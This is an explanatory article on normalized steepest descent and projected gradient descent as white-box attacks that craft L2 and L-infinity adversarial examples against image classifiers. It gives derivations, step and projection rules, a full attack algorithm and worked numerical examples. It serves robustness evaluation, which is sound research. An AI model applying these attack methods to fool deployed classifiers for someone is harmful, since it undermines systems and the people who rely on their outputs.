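# Normalized Steepest Descent as an Attack for L2 and L-infinity Adversarial Examples

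## Adversarial examples and what an attack measures

Normalized steepest descent is a method for finding adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get them wrong. At each step, it computes how small changes to the input would affect the model's loss (a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse), then moves the input a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Researchers use such attacks mostly to test image classifiers. Withstanding an attack is little evidence of robustness unless the attack is good at finding adversarial examples. The main alternative is a family of attacks that compute their steps with Adam, an optimizer better known for training neural networks. Published comparisons differ on which finds more adversarial examples.

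*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the usual formal definition. Given a natural input x, a distance measure and a small number ε, an altered input x′ is an adversarial example if it lies within distance ε of x and the model misclassifies it. The change δ = x′ − x is the perturbation, and ε is the attacker's budget. The definition assumes that such a small change doesn't alter the true class (a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat), so any change in the model's answer is an error. Many papers require that the model classify the original x correctly, while some count any x′ that the model classifies differently from x.

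Gradient-based attacks also assume a white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the model completely, including its architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel. Carlini and colleagues defend this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, the security rule that a system should stay safe even when the adversary knows how it works. A model that resists every white-box attacker also resists black-box attackers, who know less, but one that resists black-box attackers may still be vulnerable to a white-box attack.

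### Two ways to measure a perturbation

An image and its perturbation are both long lists of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The L2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L-infinity norm is the size of its largest entry. For lists this long, the two norms can give very different sizes for the same perturbation.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) got Inception v3, a classifier for the ImageNet collection of photographs, to misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which no human eye can detect. The model's input has 299 × 299 pixels and three colour channels, which makes 268,203 numbers, each scaled to between 0 and 1. Flipping the last of eight bits changes a number by 1/255, or about 0.0039. If every number changes by that much,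 the perturbation has an L-infinity size of about 0.0039 and an L2 size of √268,203 / 255, or about 2.03.

A different perturbation could change four of those numbers from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone. Its L2 size would be √4 = 2, almost the same as before, but its L-infinity size would be 1, which is 255 times as large as before.

The L-infinity ball of radius ε contains every perturbation whose largest entry is at most ε in absolute value. It is a cube that limits each entry separately, so leaving one pixel unchanged doesn't let the attacker change another by more. The L2 ball contains every perturbation whose Euclidean length is at most ε. This limits the entries jointly, so the attacker has to decide how to divide the change among them to do the most damage. In both cases, the altered image must also be valid, with every number between 0 and 1.

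Neither ball captures what people notice, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. Carlini and colleagues call this limit on the attacker "highly limited" as a description of real threats. They keep it because it is precise, and because a model that fails inside such a small ball will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker.

### The attacker's problem

What the attacker wants is a δ inside the ball for which the model's top-scoring class is not the true class y. Written as an optimization problem, the quantity to maximize is 1 if the model errs on x + δ and 0 if it does not. Gradients are useless here. Around a correctly classified image the quantity is flat at 0, and at the boundary between two classes it jumps to 1, so its slope is either zero or undefined and never points anywhere. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum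 Game*, give this discontinuity as the reason why practitioners swap in a surrogate loss, a differentiable function that stands in for the count of errors. The attacker's problem then becomes:

maximize L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f(x + δ) is the model's raw class scores, or logits, and the norm is L2 or L-infinity. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put this maximization inside a larger problem, in which a defender chooses the model's parameters to make that maximum as small as possible. An attack addresses only the inner maximization, with the model held fixed.

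Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, list the two surrogates that most attacks use. With z for the logits and z_y for the logit of the true class, they are:

cross-entropy loss: L(z, y) = −z_y + log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

margin loss: L(z, y) = −z_y + max zᵢ, taken over all classes i other than y

The cross-entropy loss and the margin loss both fall as the true class's score rises. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class, and it compares that class's score with a smooth combination of all the scores. The margin loss is the highest score among the other classes minus the true class's score. It is negative while the model is right and positive once the model is wrong, so its sign shows whether the attack has succeeded.

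Cross-entropy offers no such readout, and this can mislead an attack. Robey and colleagues construct a case with two candidate outputs, which can be illustrated with ten classes. Under the first perturbation, the model gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each, so it is very unsure but still right. Under the second, the true class has 0.49, one rival has 0.51 and the rest have zero, so the model is wrong. The cross-entropy loss is 2.21 in the first case and 0.71 in the second, so an attacker who maximizes it would choose the first perturbation and fail to produce an adversarial example. The margin loss is −0.10 in the first case and +0.04 in the second, so maximizing it would select the perturbation that fools the model.

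Robey and colleagues also prove the general version: an adversarial example exists in the ball if and only if the largest margin loss there is positive, in which case the perturbation that attains it is an adversarial example. The proof concerns the true maximum, but real attacks maximize a non-concave function and may stop well short of it, so the proof does not settle which loss works better in practice.

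Experiments comparing losses give mixed results. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objective functions and found that the best produced adversarial examples about three times closer to the original image than the worst, which was cross-entropy. However, they were looking for the smallest successful perturbation by minimizing its size plus a constant times the objective, and they attribute cross-entropy's poor result to the lack of any single constant that suits the whole search. An attack with a fixed budget has no such constant. Gowal and colleagues used a fixed budget under L-infinity and found that cross-entropy and the margin loss perform about equally well on most models, with a slight edge for the margin loss on some. A comparison of update rules should therefore use the same loss for both attacks. Otherwise, a difference in results could come from either the loss or the update rule.

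### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

A model's true robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs for which no perturbation in the ε-ball causes an error. Computing it exactly is infeasible for most networks because it requires ruling out an error at every point in a ball with thousands of dimensions. Evaluators instead run an attack and report the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly.

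Robust accuracy under any attack is at least as high as true robust accuracy on the same inputs, because an attack can miss adversarial examples, while any example it does find proves that the input is not robust. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, contrast this with ordinary testing, where the error on held-out data is an unbiased estimate. An error rate under attack is biased downwards by an unknown amount.

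*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) presents a verifier that, for some small networks, either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. The paper compares the verifier's results with those of projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard family of attacks that alternate a gradient-based step with a move back into the ball of allowed perturbations. The test networks classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, under L-infinity budgets.

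| L-infinity budget | Errors with no attack | Errors PGD found | Exact error | Robust accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 95.89% | 95.62% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 60.78% | 51.02% |

The two rows describe separately trained networks with the same architecture. The attack was nearly perfect at the small budget but overstated robustness by almost ten percentage points at the large one. That gap understates how often PGD failed, because the second network got 26.13% of the digits wrong with no perturbation. Of the remaining digits that an attacker could flip, PGD flipped a little under three in five. Tjeng and colleagues add that PGD was far more likely to miss an example when the smallest successful perturbation was close to the full budget, so that only a small part of the ball contained adversarial examples.

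The gap can be very large when a defence hinders the attack itself. Uesato and colleagues re-tested several published defences with attacks that estimate slopes from the model's outputs instead of using its gradients. Accuracy under attack fell from 75% to under 10% for PixelDefend, a defence for the small colour images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, and from 75% to 0% for a denoising defence for ImageNet. Those defences had often benefited from gradient masking, where a model's gradients fail to lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist.

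On an ordinary model, one update rule may not have much room to beat another. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting from 100,000 random points in the L-infinity ball around each image, and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find much better maxima, though they allowed that isolated, much higher maxima might exist where gradient methods rarely land. If the conjecture is right, changing the update rule would mostly affect how quickly an attack reaches a similar loss. However, the conjecture concerns loss values, and a very small difference in loss can decide whether an input near the edge of robustness is misclassified.

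### What "stronger" means

Valid attacks can only overestimate robust accuracy, so when two attacks give different figures, the lower one is closer to the true value. Gowal and colleagues accordingly define a stronger attack as one that finds adversarial examples more often. A higher average loss does not make an attack stronger. In the ten-class example above, the perturbation with three times the cross-entropy was the one that failed.

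Two attacks can be compared fairly only on the same model and inputs, with the same norm and perturbation budget. If a perturbation falls outside the norm ball, its success doesn't refute the defender's robustness claim, which covers only perturbations inside the ball.

Attacks should also be compared at equal compute. Running an attack for longer, or again from new starting points while keeping any success, can only lower the figure, so a mediocre update rule with a hundred restarts may well beat a good one with a single run. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) measures compute in queries, the total number of forward and backward passes through the model. Each gradient takes one of each, so a run of 100 steps uses about 200 queries, and ten restarts use about 2,000. Normalized steepest descent and Adam both need one gradient per step, so they use nearly the same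 number of queries when given equal steps and restarts. The count leaves out the trial runs used to choose a step size, so it understates the compute for an attack that needs a lot of tuning.

An attack's strength also depends on the model. Scionis and colleagues point out that an attack may come close to the best known result on one defence and fall well short on another. Two attacks that give the same robust accuracy may succeed on different inputs, and running both and counting every success then gives a lower robust accuracy than either alone. Showing that one update rule is stronger in general therefore requires evidence from many models.

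### Ascent and descent

Untargeted attacks increase the loss, but researchers nearly always call them descent methods because optimization problems are conventionally written as minimization. Mądry and colleagues describe their attack as projected gradient descent on the negative of the loss, which is the same as projected gradient ascent on the loss. Uesato and colleagues minimize the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, which is the margin loss with its sign reversed. They print the update with a plus sign, which taken literally would push the image away from an error. In targeted attacks, where the attacker wants one particular wrong class, the steps do decrease the loss computed for that class.

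Gowal and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their steps are ascent steps but keep the familiar acronym. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) uses the more literal name "normalized steepest ascent" for the same L2 and L-infinity steps that most others call normalized steepest descent.

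## The steepest direction under the L2 and L-infinity norms

Before each step, an attack has a current perturbation δ and computes g, the gradient of the surrogate loss at x + δ. The gradient has one entry for each number in the image, and that entry is the rate at which the loss rises as the number increases. If the attack then adds a small change v to the perturbation, the loss rises by approximately

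g · v = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + g_d v_d

where d is how many numbers the image contains. This sum is the inner product of g and v. It is a first-order estimate, which means that it treats the loss as a straight slope and ignores any curvature.

The attack needs the v that makes this sum as large as possible. Without a limit on v there is no such vector, because doubling any v with a positive inner product doubles the estimated gain. Normalized steepest descent sets the limit with a norm:

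a normalized steepest direction s is a vector that maximizes g · v over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1

The attack then adds αs to the perturbation, where α is the step size. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, include the step size in the definition and maximize over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ α, which gives the same step. They add that attackers usually measure the step in the same norm as the ball of allowed perturbations. Textbooks on minimization use the direction with the smallest inner product, which points the opposite way.

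Unless g is zero, s has norm 1, because stretching a shorter vector to the surface of the unit ball would increase the gain. If the gradient is drawn as an arrow from the centre of the ball, the steepest direction is the point of the ball farthest in the arrow's direction. On the round L2 ball, this is the point where the arrow crosses the surface. On the L-infinity cube, it is usually a corner, which may be some way from where the arrow crosses the surface.

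### Deriving the L2 direction

Under L2, the candidates are all vectors of Euclidean length at most 1. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths:

g · v ≤ ‖g‖₂ ‖v‖₂ ≤ ‖g‖₂

No candidate can therefore gain more than ‖g‖₂. The gradient divided by its own length reaches that limit, because g · g is the sum of the squared entries, or ‖g‖₂²:

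g · (g / ‖g‖₂) = ‖g‖₂² / ‖g‖₂ = ‖g‖₂

So s = g / ‖g‖₂, and the L2-normalized step is αg / ‖g‖₂. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare derive the direction the same way, but for minimization.

No other vector does as well. Write u for g / ‖g‖₂ and take any v of length at most 1. Then

‖v − u‖₂² = ‖v‖₂² − 2u · v + ‖u‖₂² ≤ 2 − 2u · v

If v gains as much as u does, then u · v = 1 and the right-hand side is zero, so v = u.

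The L2 constraint limits the sum of the squares vᵢ². Increasing vᵢ slightly raises the linearized loss by gᵢ per unit of change and the sum of squares by 2vᵢ per unit. If the ratio gᵢ / 2vᵢ were higher for one entry than for another, the attacker could raise the linearized loss further by increasing the first entry and shrinking the second, keeping the sum of squares fixed. At the best v the ratio is therefore the same for every entry, so each vᵢ is proportional to gᵢ.

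### Deriving the L-infinity direction

Under L-infinity, each entry of v can take any value from −1 to 1, whatever the others are, so maximizing every term of the sum maximizes the sum. If gᵢ is positive, the term gᵢvᵢ is largest at vᵢ = 1. If gᵢ is negative, it is largest at vᵢ = −1. In both cases the term equals |gᵢ|, the absolute value of the gradient entry. The solution is therefore

s = sign(g)

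and its gain is |g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|. This sum of absolute values is the L1 norm of g, written ‖g‖₁.

The sign step is α sign(g). Maini and colleagues point out that a single such step is the fast gradient sign method, an early attack. The sizes of the gradient's entries don't affect the step, so two gradients with the same signs produce the same move, even if one is spread almost evenly across the image and the other is concentrated almost entirely on a few pixels.

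### The dual norm

The largest possible first-order gain depends on the norm that limits v. Mathematicians call it the dual norm of g:

‖g‖_* = the maximum of g · v over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1

The derivations above show that L2 is its own dual and that the dual of L-infinity is L1. Under an L1 limit, the steepest direction changes only the entry where the gradient is largest in absolute value, so the dual of L1 is L-infinity. In every case, a normalized steepest step of size α has an estimated gain of α‖g‖_*.

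The dual norm also limits how much any attacker can change the loss. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (Li et al., 2020) shows that, for a small budget η, no perturbation within the budget changes the loss by more than about η‖g‖_*. For a large budget, the gradient may vary a lot within the ball, so the paper replaces ‖g‖_* with the largest dual norm of the gradient anywhere in the ball. This maximum is hard to find for a deep network.

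### A gradient with one large entry

An image of four numbers might have the gradient g = (10, 1, 1, 1), whose L2 norm is √103, or about 10.15, and whose L1 norm is 13. To compare two directions fairly, we must scale both to the same size in the norm that limits the attacker. The table shows the directions scaled this way for each norm.

| Vector | L2 length | Largest entry | First-order gain |
|---|---|---|---|
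| g / ‖g‖₂ = (0.985, 0.099, 0.099, 0.099) | 1 | 0.985 | 10.15 |
| Sign vector scaled to L2 length 1 = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| sign(g) = (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| g scaled to largest entry 1 = (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.01 | 1 | 10.3 |

Under L2, the sign vector achieves only 64% of the best gain because it puts three quarters of its squared length into the three entries that matter least. The L2 direction puts almost all of its squared length into the first entry, which supplies 9.85 of its gain of 10.15. Under L-infinity, however, keeping the other three entries small does not reduce the norm. The scaled gradient moves them by only 0.1 when it could move them by 1, so it achieves 79% of the best gain.

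Which of two gradients is steeper also depends on the norm. The gradient (5, 5, 5, 5) has an L2 norm of 10 and an L1 norm of 20. An L2 attacker can gain slightly less from it than from g, but an L-infinity attacker can gain much more.

In the four-entry example, using the wrong direction lost more of the best possible gain under L2, but on a real image it can lose more under L-infinity. Suppose, for illustration, that the 268,203 gradient entries for Inception v3 were independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. The sign vector scaled to L2 length 1 would then achieve about 80% of the best L2 gain. The gradient scaled so that its largest entry has magnitude 1 would achieve only about 27% of the best L-infinity gain, because that entry would typically be about 4.7 standard deviations from zero and most of the others would be scaled to far below 1. Actual gradients needn't follow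 a normal distribution, so neither these percentages nor those in the four-entry example should be taken as typical.

Step sizes in the two norms aren't directly comparable. For CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues use steps of 0.003 under L-infinity and 0.05 under L2. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a sign step that changes each of them by 0.003 has an L2 length of about 0.17, more than three times the length of the L2 step.

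Maini and colleagues also design an attack for models meant to withstand L-infinity, L2 and L1 perturbations at once. At every iteration, the attack computes the steepest step for each norm, projects each result back into that norm's ball, and keeps the one with the highest loss. Choosing by first-order gain alone would be unreliable, because it ignores both curvature and the projection. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* extends this approach by choosing among the three directions separately for each pixel.

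### Raw and unnormalized steps

A raw gradient step is αg. It points the same way as the L2-normalized step, but its length is α‖g‖₂, so it shrinks and grows with the gradient. Under L-infinity, it generally differs from the normalized step in direction as well as length. (Adam's direction is different again, although Li and colleagues describe its normalized gradients as approximately ±1, which would put it near the sign vector.)

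Unnormalized steepest descent is a separate method, and the difference is easy to miss. TTIC's *Steepest Descent and Descent Lemmas* (2026), a set of lecture notes from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, derives it from a penalty on large moves instead of a fixed limit. In the attacker's version, which maximizes, the step is the h that makes

g · h − ‖h‖² / 2α

as large as possible. To solve this, write h as a length r times a vector v of norm 1. For any given r, the best v is the normalized steepest direction s, with a gain of r‖g‖_*. What remains is to choose r to maximize r‖g‖_* − r² / 2α. The slope of this expression is ‖g‖_* − r/α, which is zero at r = α‖g‖_*. The unnormalized step is therefore

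α‖g‖_* s

It has the same direction as the normalized step, multiplied by the dual norm of the gradient. Under L2 this works out to α‖g‖₂ · g / ‖g‖₂ = αg, which is exactly the raw gradient step. Under L-infinity it is α‖g‖₁ sign(g), which is not. With g = (10, 1, 1, 1) and α = 0.1, the steps are:

| Method | Step under L2 | Step under L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized steepest descent | (0.0985, 0.0099, 0.0099, 0.0099) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
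| Unnormalized steepest descent | (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3) |
| Raw gradient | (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |

If every gradient entry were half as large, the steps in the first row would stay the same and all the others would halve.

The MIT notes divide the negative gradient by its length to find the steepest direction, then drop the division and call −∇f(x) "the direction of steepest descent". Dropping the division is harmless when only the direction matters, as in a method that searches along the line for the best step length, but it changes the algorithm in an attack with a fixed step size. Readers therefore have to check the update formula to know which method a paper means by "steepest descent".

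### The Frank-Wolfe method

The Frank-Wolfe method, which dates from 1956, uses the same direction in another way. At each step it maximizes g · v over the entire set of allowed perturbations, where normalized steepest descent considers only moves of a fixed size. For a ball of radius ε the answer is εs, a point on the ball's surface. The method then takes a weighted average of that point and the current perturbation:

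new δ = (1 − η)δ + ηεs

Here η is a weight between 0 and 1. Both δ and εs lie in the ball, and the ball is convex, so it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Their weighted average therefore stays in the ball, and the attack never needs a projection.

Subtracting the old δ from the new one gives a move of η(εs − δ). From δ = 0, the first move is a normalized steepest step of size ηε. Later moves also depend on the current δ. Suppose ε = 0.03 and η = 0.1 under L-infinity, and one entry of δ is 0.02. Frank-Wolfe raises that entry by 0.001 if its gradient is positive and lowers it by 0.005 if its gradient is negative. A sign step of size ηε = 0.003 would raise or lower it by 0.003.

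*A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (2018) argues that this makes Frank-Wolfe more "conservative" than PGD, which tends to finish on or near the boundary of the ball and so produces larger perturbations. This helps an attacker who wants the smallest possible change, but it is no advantage when measuring robust accuracy, where every successful perturbation inside the ball counts equally. Researchers still study the method as an attack, as in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025).

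Both methods take little computation under L2 and L-infinity because the best direction has a simple formula. Some other constraints have no such formula. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) applies Frank-Wolfe to attacks limited by how much brightness they move between pixels and how far. Each step then requires solving a linear program to find the best point. Standard solvers are too slow for problems of that size, so the paper develops a specialized algorithm.

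### Zero gradients and zero entries

If g = 0, every vector has an inner product of zero with it, so every point in the unit ball is a maximizer. The L2 formula becomes zero divided by zero. Implementations can avoid the error by adding a very small stability constant to the denominator, which makes the step zero. Under L-infinity the step is also zero if sign(0) = 0, a convention that Li and colleagues state.

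In both cases the perturbation does not change. If the model is deterministic, the next gradient will also be zero, so the attack makes no further progress without a new starting point. The loss may have reached a peak there, or it may be flat around an image that the model still classifies correctly. A tiny but nonzero gradient still produces a full-sized step, as long as any stability constant is much smaller than the gradient's length.

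If only some of the gradient's entries are zero, the L2 direction is still unique, and it is zero in those entries too. Under L-infinity, the direction can take any value from −1 to 1 in those entries, because they don't affect the first-order gain. TTIC's notes illustrate this in two dimensions, where the L-infinity ball is a square. For the gradient (0, 1), an entire side of the square is optimal, while for (−1, 0.4) only one corner is. The usual convention, sign(0) = 0, picks the middle of the side, but the loss after a finite step may differ along it.

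Gradient entries close to zero make the sign vector unstable. If an entry changes from 0.001 to −0.001, the sign step for that pixel reverses, while the L2 direction barely changes. The first-order gain also changes little. For the gradient (10, 1, 1, 0.001), choosing the wrong sign for the last entry lowers the gain from 12.001 to 11.999. Numerical noise can therefore change many pixels of a sign step with little effect on the gain, as long as the absolute values of the affected entries add up to only a small part of ‖g‖₁.

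### Steps that are too long

The steepest direction is optimal for the straight-line estimate, and a long step can make that estimate badly wrong. Suppose that the loss rises by exactly

10v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ − 50v₁²

when the attacker adds v. The gradient at v = 0 is again (10, 1, 1, 1), so the sign step moves every entry by α. The estimated gain is 13α, but the actual gain is 13α − 50α². The two are close when α is 0.01. At α = 0.2 the estimate is 2.6 and the actual gain is only 0.6. At α = 0.3 the estimate is 3.9, but the loss falls by 0.6.

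The sign step is also no longer the best step of its size. With α = 0.2, moving the first entry by 0.1 and the other three by 0.2 stays within the same L-infinity limit and raises the loss by 1.1, almost twice as much as the sign step does.

TTIC's notes give a condition that limits the error. If a function is K-smooth in the chosen norm, the straight-line estimate for a move v is off by at most K‖v‖² / 2. A normalized steepest step then raises the loss by at least

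α‖g‖_* − Kα² / 2

which is positive whenever α is below 2‖g‖_* / K. In the example K is 100 and ‖g‖_* is 13, so the limit is 0.26, and the sign step does indeed begin to lower the loss there.

This limit shrinks along with the gradient, so as an attack approaches a smooth peak of the loss, a fixed step eventually becomes too long and can jump over the peak, perhaps repeatedly. Unnormalized steepest descent shortens its steps as the gradient shrinks. In TTIC's analysis, it makes progress at any point with a nonzero gradient, as long as its step size is below 2 / K.

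Neither guarantee applies directly to many image classifiers. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, have kinks where the gradient jumps, so no finite K holds over the whole ball. Even where a network is smooth, evaluators rarely know K, so they have to find a suitable step size by trial and error.

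## The complete attack: step, projection, step size and start

Besides taking normalized steps, the attacker has to choose a starting point, keep the perturbation inside the ball and the image valid, and decide when to stop. The algorithm below takes an image x with true class y, a budget ε, a step size α, a number of steps T and a number of restarts R. Only the random start, the step and the projection differ between the L2 and L-infinity versions.

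1. Choose a starting perturbation δ, either zero or a random point in the ball, and clip x + δ to the valid pixel range, 0 to 1.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the surrogate loss at x + δ.
3. Take the normalized step. Under L-infinity, add α sign(g) to δ. Under L2, add αg / ‖g‖₂, with a tiny stability constant in the denominator.
4. Project δ back into the ball. Under L-infinity, set every entry above ε to ε and every entry below −ε to −ε. Under L2, if ‖δ‖₂ is greater than ε, multiply δ by ε / ‖δ‖₂.
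5. Clip every entry of x + δ to the range 0 to 1, then subtract x to get the new δ.
6. Run the model on x + δ. If it misclassifies the image, save δ and stop. Otherwise, save δ if its loss is the highest so far.
7. Go back to step 2 until the attack has taken T steps.
8. If no perturbation has succeeded, go back to step 1 with a new random start, up to R times.

The check in step 6 adds almost no computation, because the next gradient needs the same forward pass. But *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett et al., 2025) reports that the standard PGD code in three attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) runs all T steps without checking for success. The pseudocode in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) returns the last perturbation. An attack that does this can fail even if an earlier step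 found an adversarial example.

### Projecting back into the ball

For both norms, projection moves δ to the point in the ball nearest to it in Euclidean distance. Under L-infinity, the squared distance is a sum with one term per entry, and each entry only has to lie between −ε and ε, so the attacker can minimize each term separately. Entries above ε become ε, entries below −ε become −ε, and the rest stay the same.

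Under L2, suppose δ has length r > ε. By the triangle inequality, every point in the ball is at least r − ε from δ. The rescaled perturbation εδ / r is exactly that far away, so it is the nearest point. Maini and colleagues write both cases of the L2 projection as one formula, εδ / max(ε, ‖δ‖₂), which leaves δ unchanged if it is inside the ball.

The correct projection under L-infinity is clipping, not rescaling. With ε = 0.03, clipping turns the perturbation (0.06, 0.01) into (0.03, 0.01), while rescaling would turn it into (0.03, 0.005), halving the second entry even though it was already within the limit.

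Published versions of the L2 attack differ slightly in where they add the stability constant. *SDM* (2026), which presents an attack for robustness evaluation, adds it when normalizing the gradient. *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025), which attacks networks that predict brain responses to images, also adds it when rescaling the perturbation, so the result lies very slightly inside the ball.

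### Valid pixel values

Under L-infinity, each entry of δ has to lie in two overlapping intervals, one set by the budget and one by the valid pixel range. Clipping to one interval and then the other, in either order, gives the nearest value that lies in both.

Under L2, rescaling and then clipping always gives an allowed perturbation. The original pixel is valid, so clipping can only move an entry of δ towards zero, which never makes δ longer. However, the result may not be the nearest allowed point, and it can be much shorter than the budget allows.

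For an image of two pixels, (0.9, 0.4), and an L2 budget of 0.5, a step might produce δ = (0.8, 0.6). Rescaling δ to the budget gives (0.4, 0.3). The first pixel can rise by only 0.1, so clipping then gives (0.1, 0.3), whose length of 0.32 is less than two thirds of the budget. The allowed point nearest to δ is about (0.1, 0.49), which uses the whole budget. Clipping first and then rescaling gives about (0.08, 0.49), which is also allowed and much closer to that point, but still not exact.

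To find the exact projection, the attacker divides every entry by a common factor, clips the results to the valid range, and searches for the factor that makes the length equal to ε. The length after clipping never increases as the factor grows, so bisection can find the right factor. The approximate order in the algorithm may weaken the attack, but any adversarial example it finds is still valid. Short steps reduce this effect because each one pushes a pixel only slightly past its limit.

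Pixel limits also affect the step. If a pixel is already at 1 and its gradient entry is positive, an L2-normalized step uses part of its length on a change that clipping will undo, which leaves less for the other pixels. A sign step still moves the other pixels by the full amount, because the L-infinity norm limits each pixel's change separately. The problem is worst under L1, where the steepest step changes a single pixel. Maini and colleagues note that an L1 attack can get stuck pushing the same pixel past its limit, so they let it choose only pixels that can still move.

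McNeal and Ratan Murty clip the pixels only once, after the last step. The final image is valid, but some of the gradients that led to it may come from images outside the valid range.

### From one step to PGD

The algorithm developed from the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed in 2014. That method starts at zero perturbation and takes one sign step with α = ε. Its L2 counterpart takes one L2-normalized step of length ε and clips the pixels.

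A single step depends entirely on the gradient at the original image, which can be a poor indicator of how the loss changes elsewhere in the ball. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations whose inner product with that gradient was negative, so by a linear approximation they should have lowered the loss.

Alexey Kurakin, Goodfellow and Samy Bengio later introduced the basic iterative method, which repeats a smaller sign step and clips the perturbation after each one. Mądry and colleagues then started the same procedure from a random point in the ball and called it PGD. Many papers use the names interchangeably. Maini and colleagues define "projected steepest descent" as a steepest step followed by a projection. They write that its L-infinity version is "exactly the Basic Iterative Method", which the literature usually calls PGD.

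Standard L-infinity PGD is therefore projected normalized steepest descent. A claim that normalized steepest descent beats PGD under L-infinity makes sense only if "PGD" means a version with a different step, such as one computed by Adam. Under L2, "PGD" is more ambiguous because it can use either the L2-normalized step or the raw gradient step.

Repeating the step can make the attack much stronger. Maini and colleagues attacked an MNIST model trained to resist L2 perturbations, using an L-infinity budget of 0.3. The model's accuracy was 68.3% under the fast gradient sign method and 0.4% under their 100-step PGD. But in the same paper, their PGD was weaker than the single-step method against a CIFAR-10 model also trained against L2 perturbations. With an L-infinity budget of 0.03, that model's accuracy was 48.4% under the paper's own PGD, 43.4% under the single-step method and 28.5% under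 Foolbox's PGD. The two versions of PGD use the same basic algorithm, so the gap of twenty percentage points between them presumably comes from their settings or code. This gap is larger than many of the differences researchers report between update rules.

### A two-variable example

Suppose that a perturbation has only two entries, a and b, and that the loss is

3a + b + 2ab

Its gradient is (3 + 2b, 1 + 2a). The budget is 1, the step size is 0.5, the attack starts at zero, and there are no pixel limits.

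| Step | L-infinity perturbation | Loss | L2 perturbation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | (0.47, 0.16) | 1.73 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 6 | (0.91, 0.41) | 3.87 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 6 | (0.88, 0.48) | 3.95 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | 6 | (0.86, 0.51) | 3.97 |
| Limit | (1, 1) | 6 | (0.84, 0.55) | 3.97 |

The first gradient is (3, 1). Both entries are positive, so the L-infinity step raises both variables by 0.5. The second step raises them by 0.5 again, to the corner of the square at (1, 1). The third step would take them to (1.5, 1.5), but clipping returns them to (1, 1), which is the maximum over the square.

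Under L2, the first step follows the gradient and moves a three times as far as b. Increasing a makes b matter more, so the second step turns towards b. The third step leaves the ball, reaching (1.31, 0.71), and the projection scales it back to (0.88, 0.48). After that, the perturbation moves along the circle until it settles near (0.84, 0.55).

At that point the gradient is about (4.09, 2.67), which is parallel to the perturbation. The next step therefore lengthens the perturbation from 1 to 1.5 without changing its direction, and the projection scales it back to length 1. No small move along the circle raises the loss to first order, and the point is the maximum over the L2 ball.

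The L-infinity attack ends with a higher loss only because its ball is larger. The corner (1, 1) has an L2 length of 1.41, so it is outside the L2 ball.

### How far an attack can travel

A normalized step has size α, so T steps can move a perturbation by at most Tα in the chosen norm. If Tα is less than ε, an attack that starts at zero cannot reach the boundary of the ball. If Tα equals ε, it reaches the boundary only if every step points the same way. In the example, two L2 steps of 0.5 gave a perturbation of length 0.994 because the second step pointed in a different direction from the first.

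McNeal and Ratan Murty use five equally spaced steps for an L2 budget of 5. If each has length 1, their attack can reach the boundary only by moving in a straight line. Maini and colleagues allow much more movement when they test their models:

| Dataset and norm | Budget | Step size | Steps | Maximum travel, in budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity | 0.3 | 0.01 | 100 | 3.3 |
| MNIST, L2 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 200 | 10 |
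| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 0.03 | 0.003 | 100 | 10 |
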